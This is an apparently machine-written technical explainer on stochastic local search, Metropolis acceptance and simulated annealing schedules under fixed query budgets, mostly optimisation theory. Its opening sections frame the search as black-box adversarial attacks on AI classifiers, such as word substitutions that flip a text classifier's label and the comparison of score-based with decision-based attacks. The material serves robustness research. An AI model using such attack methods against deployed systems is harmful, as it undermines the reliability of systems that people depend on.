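# Stochastic local search for adversarial and high-reward inputs to AI systems under a query budget

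## The search problem and the rule for accepting worse candidates

Stochastic local search is a family of methods for finding good candidates in a space too large to examine in full. The search starts from one candidate, makes a small random change, scores the result, and continues from either the new candidate or the old one. Engineers have used it for decades to lay out circuits and plan routes. Safety researchers use it to look for inputs that make an AI system fail, and for outputs or plans that score highly on a learned measure of quality. Many versions sometimes accept a change that lowers the score, so that the search doesn't get stuck at a candidate that no small change improves. When the number of evaluations is limited, accepting a worse candidate is worthwhile only if it leads to enough improvement to justify the evaluations used.

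To set up such a search, a researcher needs a system that answers queries, a set of allowed candidates, an objective and a budget. A query is one evaluation of the system on one candidate (for a simulation, one run). The objective is the number the search tries to raise. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, explain that the budget for attacks on image classifiers is usually a maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as a failure. Most earlier work allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries, and they studied what an attacker could do with 100 or 200. Their objective is the log-probability of the most probable wrong class minus that of the right class. It is above zero exactly when the classifier gets the image wrong, so the search can use it both to compare candidates and to decide when to stop.

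### The search loop on a ten-word sentence

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a ten-word sentence, and each word has five allowed substitutes. Each position can then hold six words, which gives 6^10, or about 60 million, possible sentences. A budget of 1,000 queries covers about one in 60,000 of them. The objective in this example is the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

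A move is a small change that turns the current candidate into a neighbouring one. Here it replaces the word at one position, so every sentence has fifty neighbours. The proposal is the rule for choosing which move to try next. The simplest proposal picks a position and a word at random, which gives each neighbour a one-in-fifty chance.

Suppose the search has reached a sentence that lowers the confidence by 0.30, and all fifty neighbours lower it by less. That sentence is a local optimum, even if another sentence two substitutions away lowers the confidence by 0.60 and flips the label. Confirming that no neighbour is better takes fifty queries, a twentieth of the budget. A plateau is a region where moves leave the objective unchanged, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. A classifier that reports its confidence in whole percentages easily produces plateaus, because many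 substitutions change the confidence by less than half a percentage point.

The loop itself is short:

1. Query the starting candidate. Record it as both the current candidate and the best so far.
2. Draw a move from the proposal and apply it to the current candidate.
3. Query the new candidate, at the cost of one query.
4. If the new candidate meets the goal, stop. If it is the best so far, record it.
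5. Apply the acceptance rule: either the new candidate becomes the current one, or the old one stays.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the best candidate on record.

If a search accepts worse candidates, its current candidate may well be a poor one when the budget runs out, so the record in step 4 matters.

### The Metropolis rule

The Metropolis rule is the best-known rule for accepting worse candidates. It accepts every candidate that is at least as good as the current one, and accepts a candidate worse by δ with probability exp(−δ/T), where T is a parameter called the temperature. To do this, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the worse candidate if the number is below exp(−δ/T). With δ = 0.05 and T = 0.02, the exponent is −2.5 and the rule accepts 8.2% of the time. If T is lowered to 0.005, the exponent is −10 and the rule accepts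 about once in 22,000 trials.

The rule comes from physics. Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953), in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, used it to sample arrangements of particles in the proportions that occur at a given temperature, not to optimise anything. They shifted one particle at a time by a random amount and used the rise in energy as δ. Their published results never needed the exponential, because the particles were rigid discs and a move either left the energy unchanged or was impossible. They also noticed that if the steps are too large, most moves are rejected, and if they are too small, the arrangement hardly changes. This trade-off arises with every proposal. At the step size they used, about half the moves were rejected.

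Thirty years later Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, replaced the energy with a cost function and applied the rule to chip design and the travelling salesman problem. In their analogy, a search that accepts only improvements is like metal cooled so fast that it sets with defects. They instead started at a high temperature, lowered it in slow stages and stopped when nothing changed. This method is called simulated annealing, and the rule for lowering the temperature is its cooling schedule. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1993), in *Simulated Annealing*, credit Černý (1985) with the method as well.

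The effect of T depends on the typical size of differences in the objective. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call the temperature a control parameter in the same units as the cost function, so changing the units without rescaling T changes how often the rule accepts a worsening. If the classifier's confidence is expressed in percentage points, the same worsening of 0.05 becomes δ = 5, and at T = 0.02 the rule would almost never accept it. If typical substitutions change the confidence by only 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, the rule accepts 95% of worsening moves at T = 0.02 and the search is close to a random walk. Çalıkyılmaz, Nayak and Groppe (2026), in *A Metaheuristic Optimization Framework for Discrete Optimization under Strict Time Limits*, tried starting temperatures from 0.8 to 4 on problems such as scheduling jobs with an average length of 100. With a confidence score between 0 and 1, a temperature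 of 0.8 would accept a fall from 1 to 0 in 29% of trials.

The query budget makes the temperature harder to choose. The local optimum at 0.30 might have one neighbour that scores 0.25 and leads by one further substitution to the sentence at 0.60, while its other forty-nine neighbours score 0.10. The search then proposes the useful substitution once in fifty queries on average and, at T = 0.02, accepts it 8.2% of the time, so the first step takes about 600 queries. From there the search is equally likely to move forward or back (if every other move is much worse), and the whole crossing takes about 1,270 queries on average, which exceeds a budget of 1,000. At T = 0.005 the first step alone takes about 1.1 million queries. A higher temperature shortens the wait, but it also makes the search more likely to accept the forty-nine bad moves.

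### Elitist search, restarts and independent draws

An elitist search never replaces its current candidate with a worse one. This is the Metropolis rule with the temperature fixed at zero, so there is no temperature to set. The baseline in *SHIFT* (2026), a study of automated software testing, is a strict form of elitist search. It is a hill climber that tries each number in the input one step up and one step down, moves to the best neighbour only if it is an improvement, and otherwise stops, so it cannot leave a plateau. An elitist search that accepts ties can move across a plateau, so an experiment meant to show the value of worsening moves should include that version.

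Restarting is an older remedy for local optima. Kirkpatrick and colleagues described it as customary to run the plain search several times from random starting points and keep the best result. *Can AI be Easy?* (2026) ran local search and simulated annealing on 20 optimisation benchmarks, with 1,000 evaluations per run and 20 repeats. Local search without restarts had a mean score of 81, and its scores on its worst benchmarks were 42, 56 and 62, with standard deviations of 45 to 50. Restarts raised the mean to 97, which was still no higher than annealing's. Accepting worse candidates had much the same effect as restarting, so a comparison between annealing and a single climb from one starting point is weak evidence for annealing.

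Using restarts requires choosing how long each run should last. *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions* (2025) recounts a 1993 proof by Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman that every random-walk procedure has a best fixed run length. Always restarting after that many steps gives the lowest expected time of any restart plan that does not adapt during the search. Because that length isn't known in advance, they also gave a sequence of run lengths, beginning 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, whose expected time stays within a logarithmic factor of the best. That factor can be a problem when the budget is small. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) tried the sequence on a search driven by a language model and found that, with a basic unit of one iteration, most of the budget went into one-iteration runs and the search effort reached 2.8 times the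 optimum.

Short runs help most when results vary widely by chance from run to run. *Rewrite System Showdown* (2026), on searching for equivalent forms of a program, notes that solution quality is often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs do far better than the rest, so many independent runs can reach a good solution much faster than a few long ones. Its search restarts in two ways. A hard restart returns a run to the beginning after a long stretch without progress. A soft restart keeps the current candidate but periodically has the Metropolis rule accept every new candidate, as if the temperature were infinite.

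Best-of-N drops the local search altogether: draw N independent candidates, query each one and keep the best. If a single draw succeeds with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this probability is 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 draws. With p = 0.0001, 1,000 draws succeed only 9.5% of the time. In the ten-word example, p = 0.001 means that about 60,000 of the 60 million sentences flip the label.

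The same formula applies to restarts, with p as the success rate of one run and N as the number of runs the budget allows. If each independent draw has a 0.001 chance of success, 100 draws produce at least one success 9.5% of the time, so a local search that restarts every 100 queries has to succeed in more than 9.5% of its runs to do better than independent sampling.

Whether local search does better than independent draws depends on the smoothness assumption, which holds that small changes to the input change the objective in a small and predictable way. Independent draws don't need this assumption, but local search does, because it looks for good candidates near those it has already found. If changing a single word changes the score unpredictably, the neighbours of a good sentence are no better than sentences drawn at random, so staying close to it doesn't help.

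### What a query reveals

All of this assumes that each query returns a number. Shukla and colleagues call such attacks score-based, meaning that the attacker sees the probability the classifier gives to every class. Some systems return only the top few classes. In the harder "decision-based" setting, the attacker learns only the predicted label.

When the target returns only labels, every sentence in the ten-word example that fails to flip the label gets the same score. δ is then always zero, so the Metropolis rule accepts every candidate at any temperature until the search finds a success by chance. Best-of-N is unaffected because it only uses whether a draw succeeded. Attackers of image classifiers avoided the problem by changing the search, for instance by taking random walks along the boundary between two labels. Shukla and colleagues report that even the more efficient of these attacks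 needed tens of thousands of queries to produce small perturbations.

With white-box access, the most permissive kind, the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. One gradient calculation shows how the objective responds to a slight change in each pixel. Attackers who see only scores can estimate gradients, but doing so uses many queries from the budget. Query counts are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each query returned.

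### Success at each budget

The best method can depend on the query budget, so success at the end of a long run is a poor basis for choosing one. Shukla and colleagues plotted the share of images successfully attacked against the number of queries allowed. Their method, Bayes-Attack, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and queries where the model predicts the most improvement. It led at budgets below 200 queries, but Parsimonious, a discrete local search, and Bandits-TD, which estimates gradients, did better above 1,000. An attacker with 100 queries who relied on the final results at 10,000 would have chosen the wrong method.

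Average query counts can also mislead. Shukla and colleagues average only over the images on which the attack worked, so a method that succeeds only on the easy images looks more efficient than it is. The last column below counts every failure as the full 200 queries, using their figures for ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

| Method | Success within 200 queries | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, failures charged 200 |
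|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-Attack | 74.2% | 17 | 64 |
| Parsimonious | 72.3% | 79 | 113 |
| Bandits-TD | 56.6% | 44 | 112 |
| NES (estimates gradients) | 15.2% | 152 | 193 |

Bandits-TD looks almost twice as fast as Parsimonious when only successes are counted, but the two are level once failures are included. Bayes-Attack still leads, but by a smaller margin. Its median of six queries is also suspicious, because the first five are random points used to fit its model. At least half of its successes therefore came on the first query selected using the model. Random draws of the same coarse perturbations might have done nearly as well, but the comparison did not include them.

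*Quantum approximate stochastic combinatorial optimisation* (2026) counts every query used by failed runs. It gives each method the same query budget and reports both the share of runs that reach an optimum and the expected number of queries. Its baselines include greedy search with restarts and tabu search, which accepts worsening moves without using a temperature and forbids undoing recent changes.

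The time limit also affects which method does best. Çalıkyılmaz and colleagues compared simulated annealing with genetic algorithms and ant colony optimisation at 91 time limits between 50 and 500 milliseconds. On travelling salesman problems where the distances varied little, annealing and the genetic algorithm sometimes did best at short and moderate limits, but ant colony optimisation overtook them as the limit grew. However, they picked the best settings for each type of method separately at every limit, after seeing the results. Someone with a single query budget has to choose the settings beforehand or spend part of the budget on tuning.

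Simulated annealing needs extra care in such comparisons because its temperature schedule is designed for a specific number of queries. If a 1,000-query run is stopped at query 200, the temperature is still high, so the search is still readily accepting worse candidates. A fair result for 200 queries requires a new run with a schedule that ends at query 200.

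## A landscape with one drop: when accepting a worse step saves time

In the ten-word example, a search that changed one word at a time could reach the best sentence only by first accepting a worse one, and crossing that valley took more queries than the whole budget allowed. It is hard to tell from real systems how typical this is, because nobody knows in advance where the valleys in their scores lie. Theorists therefore study artificial landscapes simple enough to allow proofs. Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?*, analysed one called CLIFF, which looks ideal for the Metropolis rule. They kept the temperature fixed throughout each search. On most versions of CLIFF, even at the best temperature, the Metropolis rule needed more queries on average to find the optimum than an elitist search that can change several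 bits at once.

### The CLIFF function

A candidate is a string of n bits, and a move flips one bit chosen at random. Two further numbers, m and d, set the position and the depth of the drop. A string with k ones scores

k, if k ≤ n − m,

k − d − 1, if k > n − m.

With n = 100, m = 10 and d = 3, the score equals the number of ones in the string, up to 90. Adding a 91st one lowers the score to 87. Each further one raises it by a point, up to 96 for the string of all ones, which is the global optimum. Every string with exactly 90 ones is a local optimum.

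A random string has about 50 ones. An elitist search that flips one bit at a time reaches 90 ones in about 160 queries and then stays there. Restarting doesn't help, because almost every new start lies on the same side of the drop and leads to the same 90 points.

The Metropolis rule seems well suited to this landscape because the search has to accept only one loss, of three points. After that, each additional 1-bit raises the score until the search reaches the optimum.

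### Why the search climbs back

Once the search has accepted the drop, it holds a string with 91 ones. All 100 neighbours score higher. Nine of them have one more 1 and gain a point, while the other 91 have one fewer and gain three points, which puts them back at the local optimum. The Metropolis rule accepts every improvement, so the search returns to the local optimum 91% of the time. On average, it reaches 92 ones about once in every eleven drops. From there, 92 of the 100 possible moves lead back to 91 ones, but the rule rejects most of them.

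Each of those drops is already rare. Doerr and colleagues express the temperature T through α = e^(1/T), so the rule accepts a loss of δ with probability α^(−δ). It accepts a one-point loss with probability 1/α, and a larger α means a lower temperature. At α = 28, the rule accepts about one in 22,000 proposed three-point losses, and only one in ten moves proposed from the local optimum has that loss.

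### One temperature for the drop and the climb

A higher temperature would make the drop easier to accept, but it would also make the rest of the search worse at climbing. To measure that cost, Doerr and colleagues first studied the plain slope, a function called OneMax whose score is simply the number of ones. For α ≤ n, the expected number of queries is about

n ln n + α·e^(n/α).

The proof requires α to grow faster than √n. The n ln n term usually appears when bits are chosen at random, because a move has only a 1/n chance of flipping the last remaining zero. The other term comes from accepted losses near the optimum. With n = 100 and α = 10, a string with nine zeros has a 9% chance of gaining a one at the next query and a 9.1% chance of losing one. Closer to the optimum, losses are more likely than gains, so the search reaches it only through an unlikely run of gains.

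The table applies this to n = 100. The OneMax column uses the formula above. The CLIFF column, for m = 10 and d = 3, comes from solving Doerr and colleagues' equations for the expected time to go from one number of ones to the next.

| α | Chance of accepting a loss of 1 | Chance of accepting a loss of 3 | Expected queries, OneMax | Expected queries, CLIFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 730 | 136 million |
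| 25 | 4% | 1 in 15,625 | 1,800 | 8.6 million |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 220,000 | 660 million |

The OneMax figures are only illustrations, because the formula is asymptotic and becomes more accurate as n grows. At α = 10, the exact expectation is closer to 156,000 than to 220,000.

At α = 100 the search climbs well but spends nearly all its time waiting to accept the drop. At α = 10 it is a thousand times more likely to accept it, but can hardly finish the climb on the far side. The best setting is about α = 28, where the search still takes 8.1 million queries on average.

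High temperatures do less harm when the search needs only a good candidate rather than the best one. Doerr and colleagues prove that on OneMax the search takes at most about n ln n queries to get within about n/(α + 1) bits of the optimum. Even at α = 10, it reaches about 90 ones within a few hundred queries and spends most of the 220,000 queries on the last few bits.

### Flipping several bits at once

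For comparison, Doerr and colleagues used an elitist search, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, or (1+1) EA. It keeps one current string, flips each bit independently with probability 1/n, and accepts the result if it is at least as good. About 37% of its proposals flip exactly one bit. The rest flip none or several, and flipping several lets the search jump over a valley without accepting a worse string.

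In the example, the nearest acceptable string beyond the drop has 94 ones and scores 90, the same as the local optimum. To reach it, the (1+1) EA has to flip four of the ten remaining zeros and nothing else, which happens about once in 1.25 million queries. Because it accepts ties, it can also jump back from 94 ones to 90, but about two times in three it gains another point first and can no longer return. The whole search takes about 1.8 million queries on average, less than a quarter of the number the Metropolis rule needs at its best temperature.

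Neither search suits a small budget. With 100,000 queries, the (1+1) EA has about a 5% chance of finding the optimum, and the Metropolis rule at α = 28 has about 1%. Both find a string worth 90 points within the first few hundred queries and will probably return nothing better.

Their general result depends on whether d is a whole number. When n and m are both large, the Metropolis rule at its best temperature needs at least about e^d·(n/m)^(d+2) queries. The (1+1) EA, with its flipping rate raised to suit the drop, needs at most about (e·n/m)^(⌊d⌋+2), where ⌊d⌋ is d rounded down. For d = 2.5 the exponents are 4.5 and 4, so the advantage of the (1+1) EA grows like the square root of n/m. For whole numbers the exponents are equal, and the Metropolis rule can be ahead by a factor of at most about e², or 7.4. Both bounds assume settings chosen with knowledge of the drop, which the searcher doesn't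 have in practice, and the Metropolis rule is sensitive to a bad guess, as the table shows.

Doerr and colleagues also ran experiments with n = 150 and d = 3, varying m from 8 to 32 and averaging over 100 runs. The Metropolis rule was clearly slower than four elitist searches with multi-bit moves at all three temperatures they tried (α = 20, 30 and 40). The two fastest were the (1+1) EA with a higher flipping rate and a version that draws the rate at random from a heavy-tailed distribution, so that it occasionally flips many bits.

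They then gave the Metropolis rule the same kinds of moves, at n = 100 and α = 20, with 50 runs for each setting. Both modified versions did better overall than the one-flip version, but the ordinary (1+1) EA was probably the best. The Metropolis version with heavy-tailed moves beat it only occasionally, and only by a little. This suggests that the improvement came from the larger moves and that accepting worse strings added little. The authors call these experiments preliminary and tested only one temperature.

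### Ignoring the size of the loss

The Metropolis rule needs many queries to get past the drop because its chance of accepting a loss shrinks exponentially with the size of the loss. A simpler rule, the move acceptance hyper-heuristic, accepts the new string with probability p whatever its score, and otherwise accepts only improvements. Doerr and Lutzeyer (2024), in *Hyper-Heuristics Can Profit From Global Variation Operators*, describe a proof by Lissovoi, Oliveto and Warwicker (2023) that this rule solves the original CLIFF function in at most order n³ queries, for almost any width. ("Order n³" means proportional to n³ for large n.) In that version of CLIFF, a single number d sets both the width and the depth, and simple elitist searches need order n^d queries.

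The difference is already large in the example with 100 bits. At p = 1/28, the simpler rule accepts a one-point loss as often as the Metropolis rule does at α = 28, but it accepts the three-point drop once in 28 proposals instead of once in 22,000. The expected total falls from 8.1 million queries to about 12,000, far below the 1.8 million of the (1+1) EA. Accepting worse strings can therefore save a lot of time on CLIFF if the rule accepts the one large loss as often as a small one.

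An earlier analysis fits this explanation. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (2015) studied a rule from population genetics that, like the Metropolis rule, accepts large losses less often than small ones. On CLIFF, the population genetics rule did only slightly better than the (1+1) EA.

The simpler rule does much worse on another standard test function, Jump. With n = 100 and a gap of m = 3, a string with 97 ones scores 100, strings with 98 and 99 ones score 2 and 1, and the string of all ones scores 103. The drop from 100 to 2 covers almost the full range of scores. After accepting it, the search has to accept another loss to get closer to the optimum, while every step back raises the score.

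Doerr and Lutzeyer prove that, for gaps m up to order √n, the simpler rule needs at least order n^(2m−1)/(2m−1)! queries on Jump, whatever the value of p. Simple elitist searches with multi-bit moves need order n^m. For a gap of three, the simpler rule therefore needs at least order n⁵ queries, compared with n³ for the elitist searches. The Metropolis rule is slower still because it is also less likely to accept a deeper drop. At any temperature, its running time grows exponentially with n with at least constant probability.

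Doerr and Lutzeyer then combined the simpler rule with the multi-bit moves of the (1+1) EA. On Jump, the combination is at least as fast as simple elitist searches, and provably faster for wide gaps. It crosses the valley in several medium-sized jumps, accepting the poor scores in between. This is firmer evidence for combining the two methods than the 2023 experiments, but it applies only to Jump. Doerr and Lutzeyer could not extend the n³ result for CLIFF to the combination, so it may not keep that speed there.

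### Where the Metropolis rule wins

The Metropolis rule has a proven advantage on a function called DeceivingLeadingBlocks, or DLB. Wang, Zheng and Doerr (2021), in *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory*, divide a bit string into pairs and read them from the left. Each leading 11 pair adds two points. The first pair that isn't 11 adds one point if it is 00 and nothing if it is 01 or 10, and later pairs don't count. A search is at a local optimum when that first pair is 00, because changing either of its bits loses a point, although changing both gains at least one.

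Elitist searches have to change both bits in one move. With 100 bits, a move that flips exactly two random bits picks the right pair once in 4,950 tries. A search using the Metropolis rule can flip them one at a time. At α = 4, it proposes and accepts the one-point loss about once in 200 queries. The flip that then completes the pair is as likely as the one that restores 00, whereas on CLIFF the odds after the drop were 91 to 9 in favour of going back.

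The search can also run at a high temperature on DLB. On OneMax, flipping any 1 to 0 loses only one point, so there are nearly n ways to make a small loss. On DLB, breaking the rightmost completed pair loses at least two points, and the loss grows by two for each pair further left. The Metropolis rule is much less likely to accept large losses than small ones, so it rarely undoes much of the progress, even when it accepts a quarter of all one-point losses.

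Wang and colleagues prove that the expected number of queries is at most of order n² for any fixed α above √2 + 1, or about 2.41. They also prove that an elitist search needs at least order n³ queries in expectation if it keeps one current string and treats all positions and bit values alike. That result covers every way of choosing how many bits to flip, so changing the flipping rate can't bring such a search down to order n². In their experiments, the Metropolis rule was clearly the fastest method at reasonable problem sizes.

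Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues (2017) separated the effect of a valley's width from that of its depth in *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation*. They built a long path of strings, each one bit away from the next, and gave every string off the path a very poor score. On the path, the search proposes a step forward as often as a step back, unlike on CLIFF, where strings near the optimum have more ones than zeros and a random flip is therefore more likely to remove a one than to add one.

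They then placed a valley on the path, with a higher peak on the far side. The (1+1) EA has to jump over all the lower points in a single move, so its expected time grows exponentially with the valley's width. The Metropolis rule can cross the valley in small steps, and its time depends mainly on the depth. If ten bits separate the near peak from the first acceptable point, the (1+1) EA needs at least order n¹⁰ queries, while the Metropolis rule can cross a shallow valley of the same width in few queries. The advantage also holds for a series of valleys, as long as none is too deep.

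Wang and colleagues do not think this is a strong argument for the Metropolis rule in general, because the path is essentially one-dimensional and most problems on bit strings are not. They find graph bisection, a more natural problem, more convincing. The task is to divide the points of a network into two halves with as few links as possible between them. Jerrum and Sorkin proved in 1998 that the Metropolis rule takes quadratic time to solve certain random cases built around a good division hidden in advance. They did not prove that it is faster than elitist search. Wang and colleagues note that random cases of hard problems can be surprisingly easy. For example, the (1+1) EA quickly solves some random logic puzzles with a hidden solution.

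CLIFF may be unrepresentative. *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (2024) points out that CLIFF's local optima form one enormous plateau, and that a search that leaves the plateau will probably drift back even if it ignores the score. The paper instead uses OneMax with isolated local optima scattered over the slope. When the heights of these optima vary at random, elitist methods, which never discard their best string, are exponentially slower than methods that may discard it. The result concerns evolutionary algorithms that pick the best of several new strings, not the Metropolis rule, but it shows that an elitist search can do very badly on a landscape that is smooth almost everywhere.

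### Depth, width and the slope inside the valley

Under the Metropolis rule, each additional point of depth multiplies the wait for a drop by α. Lowering α would shorten the wait, but the ordinary climb may need a high α. On OneMax, α has to grow at least as fast as n/ln n to keep the running time polynomial, while on DLB a constant is enough. A temperature that works well on one landscape can therefore be useless on another, even if the valleys are equally deep.

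For an elitist search with large moves, the valley's width matters more than its depth. Each additional bit that has to change in the same move makes the jump much rarer, whether the valley is one point deep or fifty. CLIFF is less of an obstacle to such a search than it looks, because the slope beyond the drop rises. The search only has to reach a point at least as good as the local optimum, and it can climb from there. In the example, that jump changes four bits, although the optimum is ten bits away.

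The slope inside the valley and the number of moves that lead back determine how often the search must repeat the crossing. On CLIFF, the slope rises beyond the drop, but right after it ten times as many moves lead back as forward. On Jump, the slope leads back. On DLB, the valley is one step wide and the two directions are equally likely. The Metropolis rule therefore works best in shallow valleys where few moves lead back, particularly if the valleys are too wide to cross in one large move.

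All these results for the Metropolis rule assume a fixed temperature. Cooling during the search might help on CLIFF, but Doerr and colleagues are slightly pessimistic because the search already needs a fairly low temperature to reach the local optimum, before it gets to the drop.

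## Choosing a cooling schedule when the number of steps is fixed

On CLIFF, a temperature high enough to accept the drop was too high for the climb on the far side. A cooling schedule lets the search use a high temperature early, to leave local optima, and a low one later, to keep its gains. A well-known theorem gives the rate at which the temperature has to fall, but it assumes unlimited time. With 1,000 queries, the searcher has to rely on simple formulas, a few results for very small landscapes, and tests that themselves use up queries.

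### The logarithmic guarantee

*Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (Hajek, 1988) analyses the logarithmic schedule T = D/ln t, where t is the number of steps so far and D is a constant. It proves that the chance of the search being at a global optimum tends to 1 if and only if D is at least the depth of the deepest trap. A trap is a local optimum that isn't global, and its depth is how far the score has to fall before the search can reach a better candidate.

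Under this schedule, the Metropolis probability exp(−δ/T) equals t^(−δ/D) at step t. For a trap of depth D, this probability is 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the search always gets another chance to escape. If the trap is deeper than D, the probabilities have a finite sum and the search may never leave.

By the same formula, the guarantee is no use on a small budget. After 1,000 steps, the search accepts a loss of size D only once in 1,000 trials, so it can hardly escape the deepest trap. It also can't settle on a good candidate, because it accepts a loss a tenth as large half the time. Halving the temperature requires squaring the number of steps. With D = 2, the temperature after 1,000 steps is 0.29, and reaching 0.1 takes e^20 steps, or about 485 million. Setting D to 0.69 would lower the temperature to 0.1 within 1,000 steps, but the guarantee would then cover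 only traps up to 0.69 deep.

Nishimori and Inoue, in *Convergence of simulated annealing by the generalized transition probability*, consider the logarithmic schedule too slow for most practical purposes and study an acceptance rule by Tsallis and Stariolo that replaces the exponential with a power. One version accepts a loss of δ with probability 1/(1 + δ/T), so it accepts a loss of ten times the temperature 9% of the time, while the exponential rule accepts it once in 22,000 times. They prove that the search eventually becomes independent of its starting point if the temperature falls no faster than a certain power of time, which is a weaker result than proving that the search reaches the optimum. The power depends on how many moves it takes to cross the space, which is ten in the ten-word example. With this version of the rule, the temperature in that example would still be at 54% of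 its starting value after 1,000 steps.

### Formulas for a fixed number of steps

The searcher usually picks a starting temperature T₀, a final temperature T₁ and a number of steps N, then connects the two temperatures with a simple formula. Geometric cooling multiplies the temperature by the same factor r at every step. Cooling from 1 to 0.01 in 1,000 steps requires r = 0.01^(1/1000), or about 0.9954. The table compares this schedule with others over the same 1,000 steps.

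| Schedule | Temperature after k steps | k = 100 | k = 500 | k = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, 1 to 0.01 | T₀·r^k | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| Linear, 1 to 0.01 | T₀ − (T₀ − T₁)·k/N | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Constant, at 0.1 | T₀ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reheating, four geometric cycles of 250 steps | T₀·r^(k mod 250), with r = 0.9817 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.063 |
| Inverse-time, from 1 | T₀/(k + 1) | 0.0099 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |
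| Logarithmic, D = 2 | D/ln k | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Geometric cooling takes 500 steps to lower the temperature from 1 to 0.1 and another 500 to lower it to 0.01. Linear cooling keeps the temperature above 0.1 for the first 909 steps. If the searcher doesn't know the right temperature to within a factor of ten, geometric cooling is the safer choice because it gives both ranges the same number of steps. Reheating raises the temperature, either at set times, as in the table, or after a stretch without improvement. The soft restarts in *Rewrite System Showdown* are an extreme form of reheating.

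The cooling factor r has to fit the number of steps. For 200 steps, it would be 0.977. A factor of 0.9999, which suits long runs, would leave the temperature at 90% of its starting value after 1,000 steps.

Many schedule designers try to keep the search near equilibrium by cooling so slowly that it always visits good and bad candidates in roughly the proportions it would settle into if the temperature stopped changing. Strenski and Kirkpatrick (1991) point out in *Analysis of Finite Length Annealing Schedules* that the value of staying near equilibrium in a finite run is an unproven assumption.

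### Two valleys and one change of temperature

*Escaping Local Minima* (Ramachandran and Krishnamachari, 2026) analyses a landscape simple enough to give exact waiting times for a finite search. The search minimises a cost, so a trap is a valley. The candidates lie on a line with two valleys. The search starts at the bottom of the shallower valley, and the optimum is at the bottom of the deeper one.

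Both valleys have straight sides. If the first is d deep and it takes N steps to get from the bottom to the rim, each step up costs d/N. The search proposes a step up or down with equal probability. It always accepts the step down, and accepts the step up with probability 1/α, where α = e^(d/(NT)). As on CLIFF, a larger α means a lower temperature. Solving Ramachandran and Krishnamachari's equations for a search that starts at the bottom gives an expected escape time of

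α^N + 3α^(N−1) + 5α^(N−2) + … + (2N − 1)·α.

When the temperature is very high, α is close to 1 and the sum is close to N², the time a random walk needs to get N steps away. As the temperature falls, the first term, which equals e^(d/T), grows fastest. For a valley with N = 10 and d = 10, escaping takes about 150 steps at T = 10, 510 at T = 3 and 75,000 at T = 1. At T = 3, doubling the depth multiplies the escape time by about ten, while doubling the width multiplies it by less than four.

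Ramachandran and Krishnamachari also simulated a search whose moves had random lengths up to a maximum r. The formula was off by about 67%, because these moves have a third of the variance of moves of length r. After they rescaled r by a factor close to √3, the error stayed below 9%.

With both valleys in place and the temperature held constant during each run, they found that raising it from 1 to 50 always shortened the average time to the optimum. This result depends heavily on the landscape being a short line. If the second valley is also ten steps wide but 20 deep, their equations give about 880 steps at T = 3 and 380 at T = 10, compared with 400 for a random walk that accepts every move. A random walk works well with so few positions, but it would be hopeless among 60 million sentences.

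With a single temperature change, the search runs at T = 10 for τ steps and at T = 3 after that. The higher temperature helps it leave the first valley, and the lower one keeps it from climbing back out of the second. For a well-chosen τ, this schedule was faster than staying at T = 10.

It might seem best to switch as soon as the search reaches the rim. In the example, that would raise the average from 380 steps to about 520. The next step from the rim is as likely to lead back as forward, and a search that falls back has to climb out again at the lower temperature. The best τ is therefore much longer than the escape time. Writing t for the predicted escape time at the higher temperature, Ramachandran and Krishnamachari fitted the curve

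τ = 0.00231·t² + 11.09·t − 676,

which explains 92% of the variation in the best switching times they found. It gives about 1,630 steps for t = 200 and 4,130 for t = 400. It can't hold for easy valleys, because below about t = 60 it gives a negative switching time.

With a budget of 1,000 queries, the search ends before the fitted switch if t exceeds about 150. However, the curve is for the average time to reach the optimum with no deadline. Runs still in the wrong valley at the switch can take very long, which raises the average and favours a later switch. Under a budget, such a run can waste only the remaining queries, so an earlier switch may be better. The formula for t also requires the depth and width of the trap, which a searcher rarely knows. Ramachandran and Krishnamachari tried only one pair of temperatures and describe their work as preliminary.

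### Returning the best candidate instead of the last one

Ramachandran and Krishnamachari measure the time until the search first visits the optimum, whereas Hajek's theorem is about where the search is at the end. Boese and Kahng call these two views "best-so-far" and "where-you-are" in *Simulated Annealing of Neural Networks* and in the title of their journal paper, *Best-so-far vs. where-you-are* (1994).

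A search that returns its last candidate has to finish at a low temperature, but one that records its best candidate can finish at any temperature. Boese and Kahng note that, given unlimited time, a search that records its best candidate finds the optimum under any schedule that stays above some positive temperature. Hajek's condition therefore doesn't matter for such a search. They add that exhaustive search and random search are also certain to succeed in unlimited time.

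Boese and Kahng optimised 50-step temperature schedules for a travelling salesman problem with six cities. The schedule optimised for the last tour lowered the temperature steadily, and the best tour seen along the way was on average 1.7% longer than the optimum. The schedule optimised for the best tour seen raised the temperature for almost the whole run, and that tour was on average only 0.7% longer than the optimum, although the last tour was 10.6% longer. A low temperature at the start probably leads the search quickly to a nearby local optimum, after which it can move on without losing the best tour it has recorded.

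The example has only six cities, which allow 60 different tours, so checking every tour would take just ten more evaluations and would always find the best one.

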